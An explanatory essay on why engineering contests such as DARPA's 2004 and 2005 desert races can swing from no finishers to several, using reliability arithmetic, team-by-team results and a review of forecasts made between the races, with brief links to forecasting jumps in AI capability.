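# Sudden turnarounds in engineering contests and what they show about forecasting jumps in AI capability

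## Why a contest can go from no finishers to several

In March 2004 no vehicle finished a 142-mile driverless race across the Mojave Desert, and in October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The organiser, the US Defense Department's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), had offered prize money to speed up work on self-driving vehicles. In its report to Congress, DARPA (2006) gave the best distance of 2004 as about 7 miles.

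Other public challenges have changed about as abruptly, including protein structure prediction, olympiad mathematics, humanoid robot contests and the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test visual reasoning in AI. These cases matter to AI forecasters because anyone who looked only at the list of past winners would have had no warning.

Here, a turnaround is a change from general failure to clear success on a publicly set challenge within a few years. Contests usually report a pass-or-fail score, which gives credit only for completing the challenge. There is often also an underlying measure, a graded quantity that can improve while the pass-or-fail score stays at zero. For a race, the natural underlying measure is the mean distance between failures, which is the total distance covered divided by the number of failures that ended a run. A formula connecting the underlying measure to the pass-or-fail score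 explains most of why a contest can go from no finishers to several.

### The chance of finishing a course

Take a vehicle that is equally likely to fail in any mile it drives. Call its mean distance between failures m and the length of the course L. Now cut the course into n short stretches of equal length. Each is L/n miles long, so the chance of failing in it is close to L/(mn), and the chance of getting through it is 1 − L/(mn). To finish, the vehicle has to get through all n stretches, and the chance of that is 1 − L/(mn) multiplied by itself n times. As the stretches get shorter and n grows, the product settles at

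chance of finishing = exp(−L/m)

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. This is textbook reliability engineering. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's handbook, has the same expression for parts with a constant failure rate, and adds that the median life is 0.693 of the mean. A vehicle with m = 100 therefore has even odds of reaching mile 69.

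On a 100-mile course, a vehicle with m = 10 finishes about 0.005% of the time, or once in 22,000 attempts. With m = 100 it finishes 37% of the time, and with m = 200, 61%. The same improvement looks like this in steady doublings, with a field of twenty equally good vehicles alongside (the twenty fail independently of each other, an assumption that needs its own discussion below):

| Mean distance between failures (miles) | One vehicle finishes 100 miles | At least one of twenty finishes | Expected finishers out of twenty |
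|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.7% | 13% | 0.1 |
| 40 | 8% | 82% | 1.6 |
| 80 | 29% | 99.9% | 5.7 |
| 160 | 54% | over 99.9% | 10.7 |

Each row represents the same amount of engineering progress, if progress is measured in doublings of the distance a vehicle can go before it breaks down or drives into a ditch. Spectators would notice almost no change when that distance doubled from 10 to 20 miles. After two more doublings, to 80 miles, they would probably see several finishers at once.

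Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that under a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Likewise, doubling m, the average distance between failures, replaces the chance of finishing with its square root. If that chance starts at 0.005%, it rises to 0.7%, which is about 140 times higher but a gain of less than one percentage point, too small to show in the results. The largest gain any doubling can bring is 25 percentage points, from 25% to 50%, and it comes when m starts a little below the length of the course. How sudden a turnaround looks therefore depends partly on the length the organiser chose. A 20-mile race in the same desert would have had its first finishers earlier.

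The relation also holds for a task made of separate steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to one half as ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is a fixed accuracy per step. That number is about 69 at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look like a plateau on a test of single steps, therefore makes the achievable task about ten times longer.

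### Eight tasks and twenty teams

Many contests require a machine to do several different tasks in a row. A machine that succeeds at each of eight tasks 70% of the time will complete all eight in about 6% of attempts (0.7⁸). If it succeeds at each task 95% of the time, it will complete all eight in about 66% of attempts. A modest improvement on each task therefore makes complete runs about eleven times as frequent. The same is partly true of a desert course. The 2005 route had more than fifty turns of at least 90 degrees. A vehicle that took each such turn correctly 95% of the time would get through fifty of them in 8% of attempts, while one that did so 99% of the time would get through them in 61%.

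A contest with many entrants is likely to produce a finisher even when each team will probably fail. Suppose twenty teams each have an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. The chance that two or more succeed is about 61%. A forecaster who learns that each team has a one in ten chance would therefore be wrong to conclude that nobody is likely to win.

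### Where the assumptions fail

The arithmetic assumes that the risk per mile is constant, that the terrain is similar throughout the course and in testing, and that failures are independent. None of these assumptions is quite true of a real contest.

Constant risk is a reasonable description of the middle of a machine's life. NIST explains that failure rates over a lifetime tend to follow a "bathtub" curve, and the exponential formula fits the long flat bottom but not early failures or wear-out. A prototype robot is not yet in that middle period. If its computers overheat after four hours, the risk rises during the race and short tests make the robot look more reliable than it is. If loose wiring tends to fail in the first mile or not at all, the risk falls and short tests make the robot look less reliable than it is. One error can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues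 found this in language models, which were less accurate at a step when the record of earlier steps contained mistakes, although models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Recovery has the opposite effect. The formula assumes that any failure ends the run, so a vehicle that can back out of a bush and continue has in effect a larger m.

Risk can also seem to fall when it does not. Suppose half the vehicles in a field average 10 miles between failures and half average 200. By mile 50 nearly every vehicle still moving belongs to the better half, so breakdowns become rare even though no vehicle has become safer. A single average for such a field is misleading. In the 2005 race, by DARPA's table of distances, the 23 starters covered about 1,112 miles in total and 18 did not finish, which is about 62 miles per failure. If the vehicles had all been equally reliable, that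 rate would predict two or three finishers, but there were five. With so few vehicles the gap could be luck, but a mixed field would also produce more finishers than the average predicts. The same confusion affects the study of AI agents on long tasks, where Ord proposed a constant failure rate. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord has since replaced it with a declining rate, and concludes that the success curves cannot support that either.

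Varied terrain is easier to handle in theory, because the exponents for the sections add. Each section's exponent is its length divided by the mean distance between failures on that kind of ground. If a course has 90 easy miles at m = 300 and 10 hard miles at m = 10, the exponents are 0.3 and 1, and the chance of finishing is exp(−1.3), or about 27%. A team that had tested only on easy ground would have computed 72%. The ten hard miles account for more than three quarters of the total risk. The 2005 course had this kind of variation, from a flat dry lake bed to a steep, narrow pass with a sheer drop on one side. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability*, a Carnegie Mellon report, extends mean time to failure in this way, letting the failure rate depend on operating conditions. But someone must first measure the rate on the hard ground, and the organiser may keep the route secret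 before the race.

Independence between teams is probably the weakest of the assumptions. The classic test is a software experiment, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other, and in 1984 ran all of them on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures at the measured rates had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up at both universities, so shared teachers don't explain the joint failures. One explanation Knight and Leveson consider is that some parts of a problem are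 harder, and different people make mistakes in the same places.

Similarly, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two AI models often give the same wrong answer, and do so more often when both are accurate overall. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

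Shared weaknesses lower the 88% chance that at least one team succeeds. If all twenty teams share every weakness and succeed or fail together, that chance is 10%, the same as for one team. In a milder case, the course is impassable for everybody half the time, and otherwise each team has a 20% chance. Each team's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success is about 49%. The expected number of finishers is two in all of these cases, but shared weaknesses make it more likely that nobody finishes or that many teams do. For a single machine facing eight tasks, a shared cause of failure raises the chance of completing them all. If the machine's 70% success rate comes from a radio link that works on seven days out of ten, and every task succeeds when the link is up, it completes all eight tasks 70% of the time instead of 6%.

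### What there is to forecast, and who can see it

Asking whether somebody will win combines three forecasts: whether anyone will meet the challenge, when, and what will follow in ordinary use. The formula is most useful for predicting the date. If m doubles at a regular pace, going from m = 10 to m = 100 takes 3.3 doublings. That is thirteen months at one doubling every four months, or more than three years at one a year, so the forecast is only as good as the estimate of the pace. The formula is less useful for predicting whether anyone will meet the challenge, because it doesn't guarantee that m will keep growing. Progress might stop at a kind of obstacle that no team's sensors can pick out.

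A vehicle that is likely to finish a race can still be too unreliable for ordinary use. With m = 200, it would probably finish a 100-mile race but would fail about fifty times in 10,000 miles of normal driving. Normal driving also involves conditions that the race did not. DARPA told Congress that the 2005 race had shown conclusively that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at useful speeds and distances. In the same passage, it said that safe operation in all environments "remains a challenge", with city streets and pedestrians in mind.

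How early anyone can answer depends on what they can observe. Once a year, the public sees which teams finished and perhaps how far each vehicle got. After the 2004 race, it was reasonable to think success was far off. Defense Industry Daily admitted in *Drivers NOT Wanted* that it had not expected to report a winner before 2010.

A contest's organisers have more information than outsiders. DARPA screened the 2005 entrants by video, by site visit and at an eight-day qualifying event, and reported afterwards that scores at each stage correlated with results in the race. That is evidence that the scores could rank teams, but it doesn't show that they could give the odds of anyone finishing. The officials' public predictions before the race were vague. R&D World's *It's Not a Mirage* quotes DARPA's director, Tony Tether, as expecting, based on the qualifying event, to leave the distance covered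 in 2004 "in the dust of the Mojave". A 20-mile run would have met that prediction. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *22 robots finish racecourse in DARPA semifinal*, the programme manager, Ron Kurjanowicz, promised to "surprise everybody".

Short tests are a poor guide to performance on long courses. A DARPA site visit consisted of three runs over about 200 metres. By the formula, a vehicle that fails every 10 miles on average would get through all 600 metres 96% of the time. According to Princeton PAVE's *2005 Grand Challenge*, the university's vehicle had trouble with trashcans at its visit in May 2005 and performed flawlessly at a second visit in August, but it went only 10 miles in the race.

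Only the team sees its vehicle's long runs. To be 95% confident that m is at least 100 miles, a team needs about 300 miles without a failure, since exp(−3) is about 5%. Stanford's team, which went on to win, had logged many hundreds of autonomous miles by the time it described its vehicle for DARPA. Such a log is a precursor, meaning something observable before a turnaround that would have raised a careful forecaster's probability of it. But the log is private, and teams have reasons both to boast and to keep quiet.

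Judging forecasts after the fact requires three more terms. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a defined group of similar cases, such as the share of prize contests that somebody wins within five years of a first failure. A backtest checks what a forecasting method would have predicted at an earlier date, using only the information available then, so a backtest of what the public could have predicted before a race cannot use a log published after it. A selection effect is the distortion that comes from studying only the cases that became famous because they succeeded. A forecast by Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, is a small example. AAAI, a professional society for AI researchers, recounts that at a conference in 2004, shortly after the failed race, a reporter asked Thrun whether any robot could ever win, and he answered, correctly, that it would happen very soon. His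 team did not test a complete vehicle until that December, so he cannot have based his answer on its mileage, and AAAI told the story about two years later, when he had already won.

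## The desert races of 2004 and 2005

DARPA's Grand Challenge offered a prize, $1 million in 2004 and $2 million in 2005, to the team whose vehicle completed the course fastest in under ten hours. Two or three hours before the start, officials gave each team a computer file describing the route as a chain of GPS points, about 2,600 in 2004 and 2,935 in 2005, with a speed limit and a corridor width for each. Teams could work on the file as they liked before loading it. The 2005 rules barred people and animals from riding on board. After the start the vehicle drove itself, and the only signal anyone could send it was a command to pause or stop, from DARPA staff in a car behind.

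The GPS file gave the vehicles their route across the desert, so they did not have to find their own. In *Stanley*, a paper on the vehicle that won in 2005, Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) describe the race as mainly a test of finding the road and avoiding obstacles at speed. DARPA did not count on a winner at the first attempt, and its *Rules* for 2004 provided for the race to be repeated about once a year until a team won or the agency's authority to award the prize ran out in September 2007.

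### Thirteen starts and thirteen failures

The 2004 race started from Barstow, California, on 13 March. DARPA counts 15 competitors, but Scientific American's *Robots Come Up Short in the Grand Challenge* reports that two withdrew just before the start, leaving 13 vehicles that attempted the course.

Five of the 13 vehicles never left the starting area. *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* (Nagle, 2004), written for Nagle's own team, which had not raced, lists the causes. Virginia Tech's brakes locked, Axion Racing's vehicle circled the wrong way, Team CajunBot's vehicle brushed a wall, Team ENSCO's flipped, and the entry from Palos Verdes High School hit a concrete obstacle. CIMAR's vehicle got wrapped in wire after 0.4 miles. One of SciAutonics' two vehicles left the route at 0.75 miles, and its sensors searched for it for 90 minutes without finding it. The truck TerraMax backed away from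 bushes several times and stopped at 1.2 miles. Caltech's vehicle went through a fence at 1.3 miles and could not get back.

Four vehicles got further. The Golem Group's pickup had a throttle problem on a hill and stopped at 5.2 miles. Team DAD's pickup, which sensed the terrain only with cameras, reached 6.0 miles and got stuck on a football-sized rock. Bruce Hall, one of its two builders, told Scientific American that the software had steered between the two branches of a fork and had no rule for accelerating to get over a rock. The second SciAutonics vehicle ran into an embankment at 6.7 miles. Engadget's *Grand Challenge Hijinks* (2004) compared DARPA's official list of these mishaps to "a robotic comedy of errors".

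Sandstorm, a converted Humvee entered by Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team, went furthest, covering 7.4 miles. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2004) reviewed its 25 minutes of driving incident by incident in *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain*. About nine minutes in, Sandstorm hit fence posts at two gates, and two minutes later it hit a third post and spent almost two minutes pushing it over. The sensors had detected all three, but the planning software placed an obstacle where the laser's scan line crossed the planned path rather than where the obstacle stood. At the first gate, the software's detour began too late and the steering correction was too weak to matter.

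At 23 minutes Sandstorm hit a boulder. Its sensors had detected the boulder, but the software had no room to avoid it, because the team's route planners had set a corridor only one metre wide there and had placed the route about a metre left of the road's centre. Two minutes later Sandstorm reached a hairpin bend, which the planned route represented as a sharp corner instead of a smooth curve. The corner triggered a filter that discarded the laser data. Steering by GPS alone, Sandstorm cut the bend by 1.5 to 2 metres, dropped a wheel over the edge and got stuck on a rock, where it spun its front tyres for more than six minutes. In Route Fifty's May 2004 article *Robot racers*, the team's technical adviser, Jay Gowdy, had instead said that the Humvee broke off its front fender and lost its sensors with it. The later analysis is more convincing because it includes the laser readings from the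 hairpin, from which the terrain could still be classified reasonably well.

These are mostly ordinary engineering faults with known remedies. Urmson and colleagues named some of the remedies within three months of the race: planning from a map of the surroundings instead of a single scan line, allowing for GPS error, and leaving time for testing. DARPA had announced the race only 13 months ahead, and the Red Team did not have time to fully verify its software. A reader of this analysis in June 2004 would have had good reason to expect more than 7 miles from the next attempt, but much less reason to expect 132, because nobody yet knew what would stop a vehicle at mile 30 or mile 90.

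### From 29 miles to 1,112

The second race took place on 8 October 2005, on a 132-mile loop that began and ended at Primm, Nevada. The table gives DARPA's official distance for each team, beside the distance that team covered in 2004. A dash means the team had no vehicle in the first race.

| Team | 2005 (miles) | 2004 (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Racing | 132 | – |
| Red Team (Carnegie Mellon) | 132 | 7.4 |
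| Red Team Too (Carnegie Mellon) | 132 | second vehicle |
| Gray Team | 132 | – |
| TerraMax | 132 | 1.2 |
| ENSCO | 81 | 0 |
| Axion Racing | 66 | 0 |
| Virginia Tech | 44 | 0 |
| Virginia Tech Rocky | 39 | second vehicle |
| Desert Buckeyes | 29 | – |
| Insight Racing | 26 | – |
| Team DAD | 26 | 6.0 |
| Mojavaton | 23 | – |
| Golem Group/UCLA | 22 | 5.2 |
| CajunBot | 17 | 0 |
| SciAutonics/Auburn | 16 | 6.7 and 0.75 |
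| CIMAR | 14 | 0.4 |
| IVST I | 14 | – |
| Princeton | 10 | – |
| Cornell | 9 | – |
| Caltech | 8 | 1.3 |
| MonsterMoto | 7 | – |
| MITRE Meteorites | 1 | – |

Stanford's vehicle, Stanley, won in 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of Sandstorm. Four vehicles finished within ten hours, and a fifth, TerraMax, finished the next day. Officials had stopped TerraMax at sunset, about 80 miles in, and left it in the desert overnight with its engine running. It counts as a finisher here because it covered the distance without a failure, but it could not have won the prize.

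The 13 starters of 2004 all failed after covering a total of about 29 miles, or about 2.2 miles per failure. In 2005 the vehicles covered about 62 miles per failure. This was about 28 times better after 19 months, equivalent to doubling every four months. By the formula for the chance of finishing, a vehicle that averages 2.2 miles between failures has no realistic chance of driving 132 miles. At an average of 62 miles, the chance is about 12%, which gives an expected 2.7 finishers among 23 starters.

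Five vehicles finished. Luck alone would produce five or more finishers about one time in eight, so this result is only weak evidence that the vehicles differed in reliability. The qualifying event held just before the race strengthens that evidence. *Robot cars ready for desert race* (Associated Press, 2005) reported three days before the start that five vehicles had completed every qualifying run: Carnegie Mellon's two Humvees, Stanley, TerraMax and Axion Racing's Jeep. In the race, these five drove 594 miles with one failure, when the Jeep stopped at mile 66. The other 18 drove 518 miles with 17 failures, or about 30 miles per failure. Applied to each group separately, the formula predicts about 4.0 finishers from the first and 0.2 from the second. Four vehicles from the first group finished, and one from the second, the Gray Team's. Some agreement is expected because the two failure rates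 were calculated from the race itself, but the grouping is based on information that was public beforehand.

The factor of 28 is less reliable than it looks. Five of the 2004 vehicles failed before covering any distance, and a team can fix a locked brake or a vehicle that turns the wrong way without getting any better at desert driving. Excluding those five raises the 2004 average to 3.6 miles and lowers the improvement to a factor of 17. The two courses also presented their difficulties in a different order, and recalculating the averages cannot correct for that.

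### Stanley's test record

Stanford had no vehicle in the 2004 race and formed its team that July. The team measured its progress mainly by the mean distance between catastrophic failures, defined as occasions when the person in the driver's seat had to take over. The public results did not include this underlying measure.

On 1 December 2004 a class of Stanford students took Stanley to the old race course, where it drove the first 8.5 miles, further than any vehicle had gone in March. Stanford Magazine's *Drivers Not Wanted* (2006) describes students leaning out of car windows to cheer it on. Thrun and colleagues put the mean distance between failures that month at about 1 mile, but if failures came at random at that rate, a vehicle would cover 8.5 miles without one only about once in 5,000 attempts. The 1-mile figure is therefore best treated as rough. Either the average includes much harder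 ground or very early software, or someone intervened during the run.

By July 2005 the mean distance between failures was 20 miles. That month Stanley drove the entire 2004 course, with several incidents that would each have ended a race. This agrees well with the average, which implies about seven failures over 142 miles. Stanley drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a failure, including 200 miles in a single run on a looped test course. By then the team had suspended development, and the vehicle had driven more than 1,200 miles autonomously.

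| Date | Test record | Implied chance of finishing 132 miles |
|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | about 1 mile per failure | effectively zero |
| July 2005 | about 20 miles per failure | 0.1% |
| Late September 2005 | no failures in 418 miles | about 76% |

The last figure needs a derivation because a record without failures gives no average to put into the formula. Let r be the unknown number of failures per mile, and assume a flat prior, meaning that every value of r seemed equally likely before the tests. A vehicle with failure rate r completes 418 miles without failing with probability exp(−418r), so after the tests each value of r is weighted in proportion to that probability. Averaging the chance of finishing, exp(−132r), over those weights gives 418/(418 + 132), or 76%.

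Other reasonable assumptions give different answers. A flat prior gives a lot of weight to very unreliable vehicles. A common alternative, with weight proportional to 1/√r, gives them less and yields 87%. However, a clean streak always begins just after the last failure, so counting only the streak overstates the vehicle's reliability. Including that failure makes one in 418 miles, and the flat prior then gives 58%. The log supports only a rough estimate of between 60% and 90%.

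Even that range holds only if test miles resemble race miles. The 200-mile run repeated a loop. If the loop was, hypothetically, 10 miles long, the run covered the same 10 miles of terrain twenty times and did not test any kind of ditch missing from the loop. DARPA kept the race route secret and closed the area to teams in late July. If the route had contained five miles of mountain road on which Stanley would have failed once every 10 miles, those five miles alone would have cut the 76% to 46%. The team reduced this risk, but could not remove it, by also testing on the 2004 course and in Arizona's Sonoran Desert.

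The race exposed a fault that the clean miles had not. Between miles 22 and 35, Stanley's laser data repeatedly stalled for 0.3 to 1.1 seconds. The resulting time stamp errors made nonexistent obstacles appear on its map, and it swerved noticeably four times. Once it drove briefly up on the bank beside the road. Thrun and colleagues judge that the vehicle was never in danger, because the bank was drivable. The same swerve at Beer Bottle Pass, near the end of the course, might have sent it over a sheer drop.

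In July, an insider could have made a forecast from Stanley's improvement from 1 mile to 20 in about seven months. The same pace for another three months would have given about 72 miles by race day and a 16% chance of finishing. This simple trend relied on two points, one of them doubtful, and was too pessimistic about Stanley. It would still have been a far better forecast than the 0.1% chance that follows from assuming no further progress.

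### How Stanley found the road

Before both races, DARPA told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup was physically capable of driving the entire course. This and the performance of the leading teams in 2004 led the Stanford team to treat the race as a software problem and start with a stock Volkswagen Touareg.

Five laser scanners on Stanley's roof measured the ground ahead. Each sweep of a scanner measured 181 distances along a line across the road, and as the car moved forward the lines built up into a picture of the surface. Software divided the ground into a grid and marked a cell as an obstacle if two nearby points in it differed in height by more than a set threshold, for example 15 centimetres. But the car pitched and rolled, and the software's estimate of its tilt was slightly off. At 30 metres, an error of half a degree shifts a point up or down by about 26 centimetres,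 enough for the software to detect an obstacle on a flat road. The height rule classified 12.6% of known drivable ground as blocked, and such errors could force the car off the road.

Thrun and colleagues solved the problem by accounting for the time between measurements. Two points measured at nearly the same moment share nearly the same tilt error, so the difference between their heights is reliable, but the error drifts more as the interval grows. They therefore modelled the height difference as a normal distribution whose variance grows in proportion to the time between the two scans, and marked an obstacle only when the probability of a real step passed a threshold. To set the thresholds and error terms, a person drove the car over clear ground. The software treated the strip under the wheels as drivable and strips off to either side as obstacles, then adjusted the settings until its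 map best matched those labels. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground wrongly marked as blocked fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. The share of the off-road strips marked as obstacles hardly changed, from 22.6% to 22.0%, so the improvement did not come from ignoring real obstacles.

The lasers could detect obstacles reliably to about 22 metres, which was enough for 25 mph, but the team had estimated from the 2004 course that it would need 35 mph. A camera extended the range. The software found the patch of road that the lasers had just identified as drivable in the camera image and learned its colours. It then searched the rest of the image for ground of similar colour, often out to 70 metres, and kept relearning as the light and surface changed. The laser data labelled the images continuously, so nobody had to label them by hand.

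Stanley used its camera only to set its speed, not to steer, because a change of colour may just be grass. If the camera found no clear road for 40 metres ahead, Stanley slowed to 25 mph. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera, Stanley would have taken about 7 hours 5 minutes and might have lost to Sandstorm. The camera may therefore have decided who won the $2 million, but Stanley would probably have finished without it.

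Another rule protected Stanley on rough ground. An accelerometer measured vertical shocks, and after a hard one the software lowered the speed enough to keep a similar bump within a set limit, then gradually raised it again. Slowing down after a shock helps because ruts tend to come in groups. The team set the shock limit and the rate of recovery from recordings of a person driving over similar terrain. Rough or steep ground slowed Stanley on 18% of the course.

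The Stanford team's organisation probably mattered as much as its algorithms. A separate group, with no members from the groups that built the car, tested the software. The team had a crude but complete system running nearly a year before the race. The car remained street-legal, and a safety driver could sit in it and take over at any moment, which limited the harm from failures and made them easy to count. Engineers could replay recorded sensor data through new software. Other software restarted crashed programs, so some faults no longer ended a run. The radar had worked well in trials, but at the qualifying event a faulty driver program kept stalling the computer that received its data, so the team chose to race without it.

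### Old methods and a rival's failures

Most of this work built on earlier research. In June 2004 Urmson and colleagues wrote that researchers already understood the basics of cross-country navigation well. Robots had driven fast on highways and slowly over many kinds of rough ground, but their success at driving fast off road was limited. *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, in Scientific American, was harsher, summing up the results of a decade of military funding before 2002 as "a few slow and clumsy prototypes".

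Stanley drew on research from the 1990s throughout its design. Thrun and colleagues credit Dean Pomerleau's 1993 work for the idea of labelling terrain by having a person drive over it, and they cite his and others' work from the early 1990s on finding roads in camera images. Stanley's method for choosing a path in real time resembles one that Kelly and Stentz described in 1998. The filter that estimated the car's position dates from 1997, and its programs exchanged messages through a toolkit from Carnegie Mellon. Most of the new parts, such as the time-dependent laser test and the long-range use of the camera, were needed to meet the speed requirement.

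The Stanford team could draw on evidence from the 2004 race. The Red Team had shown that an autonomous vehicle could average more than 15 mph on desert trails, with a peak of 36 mph, and had published an analysis of its failures a month before the Stanford team formed. Stanford's vehicle, Stanley, had the kind of map that Urmson and colleagues had called essential. A direct influence is hard to prove, and the Stanford engineers may well have concluded on their own that they needed such a map.

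The Red Team was also the best check on how far Stanford's particular inventions explain the result, because both of its vehicles finished in 2005 with a different approach. Before the race, its 13 route editors used satellite images, elevation models and laser scans from nearly 3,000 miles of reconnaissance driving to set a speed for every stretch of the course. The team relied much more on preparation than Stanford did in both years. Its laser sat on a stabilising arm that turned to follow the road. TerraMax also finished, with the help of three cameras that software combined in pairs to judge distance.

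The approaches had extensive testing in common. *A Robust Approach to High-Speed Navigation for Unrehearsed Desert Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2006) reports that the Red Team's two robots drove more than 3,500 kilometres (about 2,200 miles) of desert trails before they completed the race. So at least two teams had private logs that somebody could have used to foresee a turnaround.

It was much easier to predict that some team would win than which one. The Red Team had planned a time of 6.3 hours for its faster vehicle, H1ghlander, which would have beaten Stanley by more than half an hour. H1ghlander had rolled over in practice a few weeks before the race. Koshzow, writing for Carnegie Mellon, reports that it had trouble with a fuel line during the race. It finished third.

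### What the organisers could see

DARPA saw the whole field improve as it selected teams for the 2005 race. Of the 195 teams that applied, 136 sent a video. DARPA staff visited 118 of them, invited 43 to the qualifying event at a speedway in Fontana, California, and chose 23 for the race.

The 2005 qualifying course was 2.5 miles long, with a narrow gate, a steep hill, parked vehicles and a 100-foot tunnel that blocked GPS. The first vehicle to try it, Mojavaton, completed it, which DARPA took as a sign that the field was far ahead of 2004's. In all, 23 vehicles completed the course at least once. In 2004, according to Urmson and colleagues, only the Red Team met the original qualifying standard.

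Accounts of the qualifying runs differ slightly. DARPA told Congress that five teams completed all three runs, while the Associated Press reported that five vehicles completed the course four times in a row. Thrun and colleagues also count four runs, with 11 of the 43 vehicles completing the first, 13 the second, 18 the third and 21 the fourth. If these are separate totals for each run, they are consistent with 23 vehicles succeeding at least once. DARPA offered every team "three or more" attempts, so the disagreement may only be about which runs to count. It doesn't affect the forecast, because every account that gives a number for perfect records puts it at five.

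DARPA reported a correlation between its screening scores and the race results but gave no coefficients. The starting order allows a rough check, since it followed the qualifying results except that TerraMax started late because of its size. H1ghlander, Stanley and Sandstorm started first, second and third, and took the top three places in a different order.

Turning those scores into the odds of a finish would have been harder. Five vehicles with four clean runs each had driven 50 clean miles between them, and the same flat-prior calculation as for Stanley's test log gives each a 27% chance of driving 132 clean miles. This estimate is poor because the qualifying course had far more obstacles per mile than the desert, which makes 27% too low, and because these five were the best of 43 and some may have been lucky, which makes it too high. Still, a roughly one-in-four chance for each of five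 vehicles made a finish a serious possibility, and newspapers had published the information before the race.

### Forecasts made between the races

Some forecasts from the 19 months between the races were optimistic and others pessimistic, and hardly any included a number. Three days after the first race, Robotic Nation's blog post *Robots are unable to meet DARPA's Grand Challenge* (2004) argued that sceptics were overlooking incremental improvement and that the robots would keep getting better, as chess computers had. The post was right that the robots would improve, but it gave no reason to expect success in the second race rather than the fifth.

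In June 2004, commenters on the technology site Slashdot debated a question that a forecaster would ask, whether an autonomous robot would win the next year's race (*Will There Be A Winning Autonomous Robot in 2005?*, 2004). Most were anonymous and few claimed any expertise. One thought that somebody might complete the course, but not in ten hours. Another saw "no way anyone will even go 50 miles" without incredible advances, and guessed ten years. Seven vehicles passed 50 miles the next year. A third blamed the whole approach of AI research, saying that a cockroach does something harder with a few milligrams of neurons. The best argument that a team could win came from a participant who wrote, "It wouldn't surprise me to see a winner next year," because no team had had any experience of the course or the task before March, and every team now had the data from all the failures.

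After the 2004 race, sceptics mostly reasoned from the distance still to go. The best vehicle had covered 7 of the 142 miles, which looked like 5% of a solution. Closing the gap required about five or six doublings of the mean distance between failures. The percentage was the wrong measure of the gap, although nobody in 2004 could have known how fast the doublings would come.

Engineers in the contest were not always better forecasters. John Nagle, whose list of failures appears above, had studied the first race closely. In June 2004 he concluded that line scanners would not solve the problem and that teams needed a scanner that captured the scene in three dimensions at once. A scanner that sweeps a single line measures each point on the ground only once, from far away and at a bad angle, and the software has to assemble the lines while the vehicle bounces. The Red Team had "the fanciest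 single-line scanner ever built", he wrote, and had crashed into a very clear obstacle.

Sixteen months later Stanley won with five single-line scanners. Nagle had identified the difficulty correctly, since Stanley's early maps were full of false obstacles because they were assembled from lines scanned by a bouncing car. He was wrong that only new hardware could overcome it. His postmortem refers to the Red Team's own analysis, which should have made him hesitate. According to that analysis, the scanner detected the fence posts, but the planning software failed to avoid them. By October 2005 Team DAD had built the kind of sensor Nagle wanted, with 64 spinning lasers, and its truck went 26 miles. Nagle's team, Overbot, did not get past the qualifying event.

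Carnegie Mellon's researchers were optimistic but vague. Urmson and colleagues anticipated "a significant further improvement" from better use of sensor data. Whittaker (2004) wrote in *High Performance Robotic Traverse of Desert Terrain*, a report printed in December 2004, that analyses and field trials suggested off-road speeds even above 30 mph might be possible. Whittaker led the Red Team and had access to test data, but his forecast concerned speed, while the open question was how far a vehicle could go without a failure. Stanley won at an average of 19 mph, and all but one of the finishers were well within the time limit.

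Some experts' pessimism became public only after the race. Scientific American's *Robot Race Backgrounder* (2006) mentions veteran roboticists who had predicted that the challenge would remain unmet for years, without naming them or dating their predictions. Their views may have been common, but nobody can score them as forecasts. Defense Industry Daily's doubts can't be scored either, because it disclosed them only after the race.

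### The prize, the entrants and the course

Between the two races, DARPA doubled the prize and applications rose from 106 to 195. These changes could have produced more finishers even if the pace of engineering had not changed. The table of distances provides a partial test of this explanation.

Thirteen of the 23 vehicles in 2005 came from organisations that had also started in 2004. They covered 729 miles with ten failures, or about 73 miles per failure, compared with about 48 for the ten vehicles from newcomers. Three of the five finishers, Carnegie Mellon's two and TerraMax, were from returning organisations. Without the new teams, the race would still have had those three finishers, two of them within ten hours. The turnaround therefore didn't depend on new entrants, although they made it look bigger by providing the winner and the Gray Team.

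The effect of the money is harder to isolate, because every team faced the same prize. The prize is unlikely to have been the main incentive for the leading teams. Route Fifty estimated the parts and labour in the Red Team's 2004 vehicle at $3 million, three times what the team could win. The extra million offered in 2005 may have attracted more applicants and sponsors, and fear of being beaten may have made the returning teams work harder. A simpler explanation for the improvement is that teams had another 19 months to work on existing vehicles, which fits the Red Team's complaint about the first schedule. The 2004 result therefore understated what the methods of the time could do, because the vehicles were only half-tested, and part of the later improvement came from teams getting known methods to work.

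The 2005 course made it easier to achieve a high number of miles per failure. The 2004 route put its difficulties first. It had seven turns in the first three miles and became narrow and steep at the fifth, according to AFCEA's *Racing Toward Robotics*, and the flatter, straighter part lay beyond mountains that no vehicle crossed. The 2005 route opened on a dry lake bed and left Beer Bottle Pass for the end. The order of the sections doesn't affect a vehicle's chance of finishing, because it has to survive all of them, but it greatly affects miles per failure. Weak vehicles in 2005 covered easy miles before they failed, while in 2004 they reached the mountains almost at once. The factor of 28 therefore exaggerates the improvement, by an amount that nobody can compute from the race results.

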